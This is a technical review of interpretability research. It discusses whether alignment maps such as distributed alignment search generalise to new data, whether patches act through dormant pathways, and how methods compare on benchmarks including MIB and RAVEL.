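A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps may not matter for the maps researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested RevNets as alignment maps. RevNets are neural networks that can run backwards, as an alignment map must.

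Their clearest test used small networks in which they had installed a known algorithm. The networks evaluated "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. This can be done by evaluating the two brackets separately and then combining them, or by evaluating "A or C" and then checking B. They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first method in its second layer. At that layer, linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA for the first method and about 0.75 for the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. When they installed the second method instead, linear maps reached higher IIA for the second method than for the first, which scored about 0.65, and non-linear maps again fitted both.

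The test examples in this experiment were new but came from the same distribution as the training data. Good accuracy on them therefore did not show which algorithm the network used, even though the researchers knew which one it was.

They also tried the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with every model. The alignment was perfect even in models with random weights. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

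The largest model began to improve on the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

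Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the task of judging whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, a RevNet could not align a network with an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector. Its IIA stayed below about 0.55 even on the 1.28 million training examples. When the training set was cut to 1,000 examples, the same map fit them almost perfectly, with accuracy above 0.99.

### Why generalisation matters here

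The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a sample. The map in the proof needs an entry for every combination of base and source, and each entry depends on exact knowledge of the network. Training supplies only some of these combinations, and the theorem doesn't imply that a map fitted to them will be right for the rest. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

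Because of this gap, researchers may be able to resolve the dilemma by allowing a flexible map and then testing it on inputs unlike those used to train it. A map that has located something the model uses has a better chance of passing this test than a lookup table, which should fail.

Sutter and colleagues' main indirect-object experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. They repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names. With random weights, even complex maps no longer produced an alignment. With trained weights, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. The researchers write in their main discussion that the map fails to generalise to new names, but their detailed results show this failure only in the random model.

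Changing the names separated a model that could do the task from one that could not, whereas both had scored perfectly on the earlier test with shared names. However, this is a single comparison in one size of model, and only the names were new. The smaller trained models would be a harder test. They cannot do the task but have learned a good deal about English names and word order, so a map might use that knowledge to do the task itself and generalise to new names.

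### A variable that exists only on the data used to find it

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a philosophical argument for testing on new data. They compare the theorem to an older objection in the philosophy of mind, associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle. The objection is that if any mapping from a system's states to a computation's states counts as implementing that computation, then almost everything implements almost every computation.

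A common response is to restrict the allowed mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that even a contrived mapping can establish implementation, since it lets us control the system in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. They think this control would be nearly all we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But we almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks that interest us are also open-ended, so no test set covers them completely.

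They illustrate this with a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. If she succeeds with shapes and faces, we might conclude that she has an internal state representing "these two are the same". But if she fails with arrows, even though she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should withdraw that conclusion. At best, the state represents sameness within a limited domain.

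A variable found with a method such as DAS may be realised only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that this risk grows as supervised methods become more powerful and better able to overfit. They consider an explanation more likely to extend to new inputs if its variables correspond to parts of the system's own mechanism. If the mapping is contrived, there is no reason to expect a new input to set the variable correctly.

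They may be too reassuring about how hard contrived mappings are to find. They say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks, which is true for the algorithm that copies the first vector. But in several other experiments the maps reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including in networks with random weights.

As with Kumon and Yanaka's results, failure on out-of-distribution (OOD) data would not by itself show that DAS overfitted. The model may use the variable on the training inputs, and if so, only the claimed scope of the finding was wrong.

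### Would success on new data settle the matter?

Success on OOD data is good evidence against a lookup table, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. In the spelling example, suppose a researcher tests the tilted direction on questions, relative clauses and newspaper sentences. If the nouns are still regular, the direction will score 1.21 on all of them, because spelling still matches number. One ordinary template with "boss" and "children" would be a more informative test, because a final "s" would no longer indicate a plural.

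The choice of score can also hide a problem. When the cue is absent, the tilted direction has 85% of the true direction's effect. With the probabilities used earlier, it would raise the chance of "are" from 0.1 to 0.83, which would count as a complete success under IIA. If every test pair lacked the cue, the tilted direction would score 100% on IIA, even though it has only 50% of the full effect when the cue is reversed.

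Even if a map works on all data, other maps may work too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can exist between the same network and causal model. New data can rule out some of them, but several may remain, and they may locate the variable in different parts of the activation. A swap can also reliably control the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that pass tests on held-out data.

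According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), exact abstractions usually assume a fixed environment, and the distribution used to learn an abstraction affects how well it generalises. Causal abstraction theory also has a stricter requirement, called uniformity, that the abstraction hold in every one of infinitely many environments. No experiment can check them all, so researchers have to rely on data where the most likely shortcuts fail.

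## Can a patch work through a pathway the model does not normally use?

Testing on new data can reveal that a learned direction depends on a cue in its training sentences, but it may not reveal that a direction controls the output through a part of the model that normally plays no role in the task. Makelov, Lange and colleagues reported a direction of this second kind in GPT-2 Small in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) and called it an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that it was not an illusion. The two sides mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of.

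### Two coordinates that do nothing separately

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, the dormant coordinate, can push the model from "is" towards "are", but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. The second, the disconnected coordinate, is 0 when the subject is singular and 1 when it is plural, but later layers do not use it. The output weights are therefore r = (1, 0). If the base sentence has a singular subject and the source sentence a plural one, their activations are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the source minus the base is d = (0, 1).

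| What the swap replaces | Patched activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Dormant coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Disconnected coordinate | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The source lies 0.71 further along the diagonal than the base, so the swap adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5). The difference in the disconnected coordinate determines how far the activation moves, and the part of that movement along the dormant coordinate changes the output. The model never produces the activation (0.5, 0.5) on its own.

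In the spelling example, patching the whole activation scored 1.00, and DAS found a distorted version of a real direction. Here the whole patch scores 0, so there is no real direction to find. A direction at an angle α to one of the axes has an effect of cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a method that maximises the effect will find the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues also built a small network in which such a patch works perfectly. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns x, and only the third unit carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and the patch replaces the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from an input of 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the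 third unit instead also gives 5, so the output alone is not enough to tell which direction the network normally uses.

### An MLP block outside the circuit

MLP blocks give a patch many ways to work through a pathway the model does not normally use. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation have no effect on the block's output. The block can also write to almost any direction in the stream, including directions it does not write to on a given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect this problem wherever an earlier head sends information to a later head through the residual stream. An MLP block between the two heads will pick up the information even if it does not use it, and could write to the direction that the later head reads.

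Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task. In the known circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between them, but the original study of the circuit found that it did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this block's neurons and another on the residual stream just after it. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model give the wrong name.

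The main score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
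| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Without the direction's disconnected part, most of this effect disappeared. The disconnected and remaining parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the 0.71 each expected from the diagonal example.

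The residual stream direction did much better on the same check. The check is less exact there because every part of the stream is connected to something that follows. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a part as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads could not use it to direct their attention.

They also trained a direction on an MLP block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name even more than the original direction had. A random block has learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on the block's position in the model rather than on what it computes.

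### Changing a fact with one direction

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, across eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction on one MLP block's activation at the last token of the subject, so that the swap would make the model give the other fact's answer.

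The swaps often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part of the direction made them fail. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the rest of the direction.

The result also helps explain why ROME, a model-editing method that changes a fact by slightly altering one MLP block's weights, can work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues proved that for each of their patches, some edit of this kind has the same effect on the block's output at the patched token. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

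### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept much of this. They reproduced the indirect-object results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and they agree that the geometry is common. But they object to the word "illusion" because they see these cases as facts about how networks represent information.

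Sentences change activations in many dimensions, including some that later layers ignore, and a genuine representation may lie partly in these disconnected dimensions. If it does, removing the disconnected part will weaken the patch even though the direction is a good one. Wu and colleagues show this with the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit the correct direction, but part of it is disconnected because a change in the second unit can offset a change in the third. Without that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so the correct direction fails the test.

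The 20% figure depends on how the test is done. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code stretches it back to a length of one. (Wu and colleagues mention the stretching but expect it to make the loss larger.) With stretching, the output is 5 again, so the correct direction passes, but the diagonal direction passes too. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so every candidate that affects the output turns into that direction once its disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate good from bad directions in this network, though their calculation overstates the problem.

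They also argue that the network has more than one correct description. Its calculation becomes x − x + x when measured along the two diagonals of the first two units. On this reading, the diagonal direction carries a real copy of the input, which another direction cancels. The longer version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), concedes that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in this small network, because rotating the coordinates can exchange the directions they describe with the correct direction.

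The rest of the reply concerns the experiments. Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets about 92% of the prompts right. They regularly see much higher figures, including around 85% on out-of-distribution tests of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. They also distrust the logit score, which would be about 50% even if the patch lowered the probability of the right name only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

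Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is the most relevant to generalisation. Each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it needed only to return the source's answer. Many directions could do that, and none would tell us much about how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on separate ones. They expect the single-fact directions to fail such a test. If a direction did generalise, they would take this as evidence that it matched a more interesting algorithm.

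### What is still in dispute

The criticism of the factual experiment seems right, but it does not apply to the indirect-object experiment. There, Makelov and colleagues trained on two templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. The MLP direction scored its 46.7% on this test data.

In GPT-2, unlike in the example of 0.505 and 0.5025, the average difference in logits was about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a large change for one block, even though it rarely reverses the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads usually contribute to a task like this, so patching any one of them might not reverse the answer either.

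The harder disagreement is over whether the activation holds two copies of the subject's number that cancel out. One could say it does in the two-coordinate example, because the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), has an effect of −0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this possible but implausible, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a matched pair. The experiment with random weights supports the paper's view.

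*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a more general reason for doubt. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have a negative effect. In an example like the one above, the negative effect arises only because the second swap undoes the movement that the first one made, so it is not evidence of a separate mechanism.

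Stating the claims precisely resolves part of the dispute. Patching the diagonal direction does control the output, which may be enough for a researcher who only wants to steer the model. But the patch is misleading as evidence that the model uses this direction when it reads an ordinary sentence. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The conference version adds that the problem does not make subspace patching unfit for interpretability. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats the problem as a reason for caution, since a feature can have a plausible label and the expected effect on the output while acting through the wrong pathway.

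Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. Makelov and colleagues found it in two settings and recommended applying DAS to the residual stream, because everything written earlier at that token must pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

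Patching in the residual stream does not completely avoid this problem, however. *Whose Effect Is It?* trained DAS there in six models with up to a billion parameters. At most of the places tested, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and some directions had an effect where the whole activation had no significant one. Most of the extra effect came from changes in what later heads attended to. Dormant pathways in MLP blocks are therefore probably one form of a wider problem.

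### Activations the model never produces itself

The patched activation (0.5, 0.5) lies outside the range that natural sentences produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such activations are and when they matter. It tests three kinds of intervention in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a subspace with Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other.

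They consider a departure harmless if later layers don't use it. For example, if only the sign of a coordinate affects the answer, changing its value from 2 to 5 doesn't undermine a claim about the answer. It might still undermine a claim about an intermediate calculation, so whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is active only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above 0, which never happens on natural inputs. One natural class B activation is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now assigns the input to class A, as the researcher predicted, but only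 because the third unit has become active. When the same patch is applied to another class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through a unit that natural class A inputs also activate.

Such a patch can also have effects that the original test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, a separate signal from the context can make the network choose a third class, C. After the patch, a signal of 0.8 is enough to do this, but with any natural activation it would not be. Tests run only without this signal would miss the effect.

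Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

The tests of OOD accuracy used only artificial data and small networks, which classified vectors with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The alignment was trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Training with a version of the new loss alone gave higher OOD accuracy than training with the usual DAS loss. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in OOD accuracy, and a 0.1 increase in distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points.

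The result is promising, but the 30 runs combined three training losses, which may also affect accuracy in other ways. The new loss penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues note that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. There is no evidence yet that the loss helps a direction found in a language model generalise to new sentences.

### Patching a whole component

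Activation patching copies an activation that the model produced on the source sentence into a run on the base sentence, and the resulting combination of activations may never occur naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every point made by mixing coordinates this way. The same reasoning applies if the coordinates are the outputs of two attention heads.

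Whole-component patching can therefore produce the right answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, even though it involves no training. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If a researcher patches only h₂, the activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and the output is −1, which matches the source and makes h₂ appear to carry the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but partial cancellation would cause a smaller error of the same kind.

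*Whose Effect Is It?* reports a possible case of a patch working through a pathway the model does not normally use, in Pythia 410M on film reviews. In layers 14 and 15, patching the whole residual stream at the adjective and the verb changed the output by 120% to 122% of the difference between the outputs for the two complete sentences, so mixing the two runs had a larger effect than using the full source sentence. Pythia 410M was the only one of seven models where this happened.

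Whole-component patching can also miss a real contribution, because other components sometimes compensate for the change. A score of zero for the whole MLP block is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a learned direction there is misleading. Makelov and colleagues also supported their interpretation with the random-weights experiment and an existing analysis of the circuit.

If the base and source sentences have the same length, replacing the residual stream at every token in a layer avoids unnatural combinations, because the rest of the run becomes the source run. But this doesn't show where in the layer the information is. Narrower patches can show this, but they risk creating combinations that the model never produces. DAS adds to the risk because its training favours large effects.

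### Why this differs from overfitting

Unlike an overfitted direction, the diagonal direction in the two-coordinate example keeps its effect of 0.5 on new sentences, as long as the disconnected coordinate still tracks the subject's number. Testing on more varied nouns and templates would not reveal that the patch works through a pathway the model does not normally use, because the subject's number would still determine how far the swap moves the activation.

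The two faults can occur together, as they probably did in the directions for single facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. An unnatural pathway might also stop working on new data, for example if later layers respond differently to an unusual activation in longer sentences. This could explain some of the drop that Kumon and Yanaka measured for DAS.

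If DAS had kept its full effect on the unfamiliar sentences, this would have shown that the direction reliably controls the model's choice of the next word, but not that the model uses the direction to make that choice. Patching the whole activation on the same sentences provides some of that evidence, because a learned direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect where patching the whole activation has none.

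## When do supervised methods hold up on held-out data?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) sometimes does well on unfamiliar prompts. In the causal-variable part of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that it usually beat the alternatives, even on a task whose test prompts had new names and templates. Kumon and Yanaka also changed the words and the template, and found that DAS lost some of its effect. These results are compatible, partly because the two studies scored different things and trained DAS under different conditions.

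### What a swap has to achieve

Mueller and colleagues compare five ways of isolating a hypothesised variable, such as the carried digit in addition, so that a swap changes that variable and nothing else:

- **Full vector:** swap the whole activation, with no training.
- **Masked neurons:** train an on-off switch for each coordinate of the activation, and swap the coordinates that are on.
- **Masked principal components:** do the same after rewriting the activation along the directions in which it varies most.
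- **Masked SAE features:** do the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder.
- **DAS:** train the directions themselves.

The masks learn from the same labelled answers as DAS, so only the full vector is free of supervision.

Suppose the base prompt is a multiple-choice question whose answer, "pink", is option D. In the source prompt, the options are labelled E, Z, F and L, and "pink" comes third, so the answer is F. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first determines the position of the right answer and then looks up its label. Copying only the position from the source prompt should make the model answer C, the third label in the base prompt. Copying only the label should make it answer F.

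Swapping the full vector copies both variables, so it cannot produce C. (It still passes some tests of the position variable, because in other pairs both swaps should give the same answer.) A low score for the full vector therefore shows that the swap moved too much, but not whether activation patching transfers to new data. In Kumon and Yanaka's experiment, the correct result was always the source's own answer, which favours swapping everything.

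### How new the test data are

The indirect-object task has the strictest split. Mueller and colleagues collected 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided them into four non-overlapping groups, one each for the training, validation, public test and private test sets. The test prompts therefore use templates, names, objects and places that don't appear in the training prompts, though every prompt still describes two people in a place, one of whom gives something to the other.

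They describe no such separation for the other tasks. The addition problems cover every pair of one- and two-digit numbers in the same six wordings. The multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects share one layout. The school science questions, from the ARC dataset, vary more because people wrote them for exams, but they also share a layout. The last task asks for the country, continent or language of a city.

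Mueller and colleagues do not say whether their scores for causal variables come from the public or the private test set. This hardly matters for the indirect-object task, because both sets use unseen names and templates.

### Results on questions, cities and sums

The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer in Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

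| Variable | Full vector | Masked SAE features | Masked neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Colour questions: label | 77 (100) | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 47 (72) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Science questions: label | 68 (100) | 74 (94) | 85 (100) | 88 (99) |
| Cities: continent | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
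| Cities: country | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Cities: language | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Addition: carried digit | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, and SAE features do worse than ordinary neurons. The averages are more informative than the best-layer scores, because swapping the full activation at the last token after the last layer always gives the right label.

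On the city test, a swap that did nothing would score about 50%, because the answer should change in half the test pairs and stay the same in the other half. DAS scores 58%, so it has only partly isolated the country.

Arora and colleagues found a similar ranking on their grammar tasks, using held-out sentences built from the same templates as the training sentences. DAS consistently found the most effective directions, followed by linear probes, which are trained to predict the concept from the activation. The researchers attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. Because the held-out sentences were similar to the training sentences, DAS's high rank doesn't rule out overfitting.

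### Success with about 110 questions

The colour task has only 110 training questions, which gave about 300 training pairs. For the label, DAS swapped half of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and still averaged 94% on new questions. The subspaces for four-digit addition described earlier also took up about half the activation and were trained on more pairs, but they failed on most held-out pairs. So a method with far more parameters than examples may or may not work on new data.

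The position is a better test than the label, because near the end of the model almost anything that controls the prediction will succeed on the label. DAS averaged 77% on the position using 16 dimensions, which take about 65,000 numbers to specify. The test set has only 50 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but DAS was 31 points ahead of the full vector.

The lack of data hurt principal components more than DAS, although finding principal components requires no labels. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, masked components averaged 22% on the label and DAS averaged 86%. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to find good components. So a small dataset does not necessarily hurt DAS by itself, at least when the test questions closely resemble the training questions.

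### Indirect objects with new names and templates

For indirect objects, Mueller and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and four attention heads that earlier research had found to steer the model away from the repeated name. These heads carry two signals about the person who is giving something: that person's position in the sentence (first or second) and their name. A regression on the effects of swapping the heads gave the formula

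logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005P + 0.768N.

The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. P is 1 if the position signal matches the prompt and −1 if the swap has reversed it, and N is defined the same way for the name signal. The formula predicts a logit difference of 2.82 without a swap, −1.19 if only the position signal is reversed, and 1.29 if only the name signal is reversed. The score is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower is better.

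| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Masked principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Masked neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

DAS has the lowest error for both signals, but it only barely beats masked neurons on the position. An error of 2.20 means the predictions are typically off by about 1.5 logits, which is tolerable for the position because reversing it should change the logit difference by 4.0. For the name, the predictions are typically off by 1.4, nearly as much as the whole predicted change of 1.5. Some of this error is unavoidable because the formula predicts the same value for every prompt with the same signals, but Mueller and colleagues do not estimate how much.

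The choice of heads mattered more than the choice of method. Swapping whole heads gave an error for the position of between 2.45 and 12.03, depending on which of the four heads were included. DAS had an advantage from the start because earlier researchers had already located these heads.

There is also no matching score for familiar names and templates, so we cannot tell whether DAS lost accuracy on the new ones. The result shows only that a trained subspace still separated the two signals slightly better than the alternatives when both words and templates were new.

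The circuit half of the benchmark compares trained methods with activation patching more directly. One method, uniform gradient sampling, trains a mask over the model's connections. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits in GPT-2 score 0.75. On the private indirect-object prompts, the trained mask scored 0.04 in GPT-2, against 0.01 for patching every connection separately. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the mask scored 0.02 and patching scored 0.48, though Mueller and colleagues ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow. All four scores were within 0.01 of those on the public test set. A trained method can therefore match or beat patching on unseen names and templates.

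### A variable that may not be there

DAS did much worse on the carried digit in addition problems than on the colour questions, even though it had about 30,000 training pairs for the carried digit, a hundred times as many. In Gemma 2 2B, no method beat chance on the carried digit.

Even the modest score in Llama is probably too high. In half the pairs, the base and source answers differ only because of the carry. For example, the base might be 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82. If the swap removes the carry, the model should answer 82, which is also the source's answer. A swap that copied the tens digit of the source's answer would therefore pass without changing any carry.

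The other half are random pairs, like the earlier example of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, where removing the carry gives 32 but copying the tens digit would give 72. Mueller and colleagues report total failure on these pairs. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or store it in a form that linear methods cannot isolate. If the variable does not exist, more training data would not help. Testing only on the first kind of pair would have hidden the problem.

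### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

The city questions come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of making a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French.

Huang and colleagues gave each method two scores and averaged them for an overall score. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. They tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

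One split tests new entities in familiar templates, and the other tests familiar entities in new templates. DAS has almost the same overall score on both, 56.5% and 57.3%, so it seems to generalise equally well to either change. The full vector scores 40.5% and 39.5%.

However, the overall score hides a large difference. The next table averages the detailed results over the five kinds of entity. Multi-task DAS is a version of DAS that Huang and colleagues also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

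| Method | Cause, new entities | Cause, new templates | Isolation, new entities | Isolation, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 53.1% | 53.8% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| DAS | 47.7% | 63.5% | 65.2% | 51.1% |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5% | 48.2% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

DAS changed the target attribute much less often for new entities than for new templates. It also disturbed the other attributes less often, so its overall score was almost the same in both cases. A swap that does nothing gets a perfect isolation score because it leaves the other attributes unchanged. When a method loses its effect, better isolation can therefore offset part of the drop in its overall score.

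Swapping principal components usually meant swapping nearly the whole activation, because the method tended to score best with the largest number of components. It changed the target about equally often on both splits. This is close to Kumon and Yanaka's pattern, in which a broad swap holds steady while DAS weakens on new vocabulary. A clear example is the laureates' country of birth, which DAS changed 72.8% of the time with new templates but 25.3% with new people. Principal components changed it 73.2% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. Huang and colleagues tuned the number of dimensions on validation data, so the DAS subspaces for the two splits may differ in size, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

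The extra training in multi-task DAS helped on unseen cities, where the isolation score rose from 51% to 90%, although the cause score fell from 73% to 57%. For the past tense of unseen verbs, the cause score fell from 92.0% to 1.2%.

### Why the layer may matter

Cities are the exception to the drop on new entities. DAS had an average cause score of 73.0% on unseen cities and 75.3% with unseen templates. Huang and colleagues ran the city swaps at layer 16 and all other swaps at layer 7. They also tested different layers for a city's country. The features that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on unseen cities, but the cause score was fairly high from layer 8, and the overall score was highest at layer 16.

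A plausible explanation is that the early layers mostly identify the person or thing, and later layers look up its attributes. Layer 7 may have no general "country of birth" feature, in which case training can only fit the people in the training data. A near-complete swap still works because it copies over nearly all of the new person's representation, and the later layers look up that person's country as usual.

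Linear probes at layer 7 fit this explanation. For familiar entities in new prompts, they predicted every attribute with at least 99% accuracy. For unseen laureates, they predicted the country of birth correctly 63% of the time and the year of birth 1% of the time. Probes measure what can be read from an activation, not what the model uses, but these results show how easily a method can memorise entities, which testing on new templates alone would not have revealed.

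This explanation is uncertain because the layer and the kind of entity changed together. DAS also changed the past tense of unseen verbs 92.0% of the time at layer 7, but on most trials that swap changed the verb's other attributes too.

### More flexible featurizers

In 2025 a workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS from one team. One adds a small non-linear neural network, and the other a single non-linear function. These are the averages over layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

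| Variable | DAS | Single non-linear function | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carried digit | 54 | 53 | – |

Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' work on non-linear maps as a warning that such featurizers may find features the model does not have. They ask for further checks that the model itself uses the features.

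The warning is less worrying here for three reasons. The simpler method did as well on the cities as the more expressive one, so the gain may come from how the methods train rather than from their flexibility. The simpler method also gained nothing on the carried digit, where a featurizer able to invent variables should have succeeded easily. According to the organisers, the extra network operates only during training, which would also limit its ability to work as a lookup table on test prompts.

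The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the submissions and DAS may have been tested on different prompts. The organisers state that they evaluate uploaded featurizers on the private test set, but the DAS figures are the ones already published with MIB. The circuit comparison seems to have the same problem, since its baseline scores are labelled "private test set" but match MIB's public scores.

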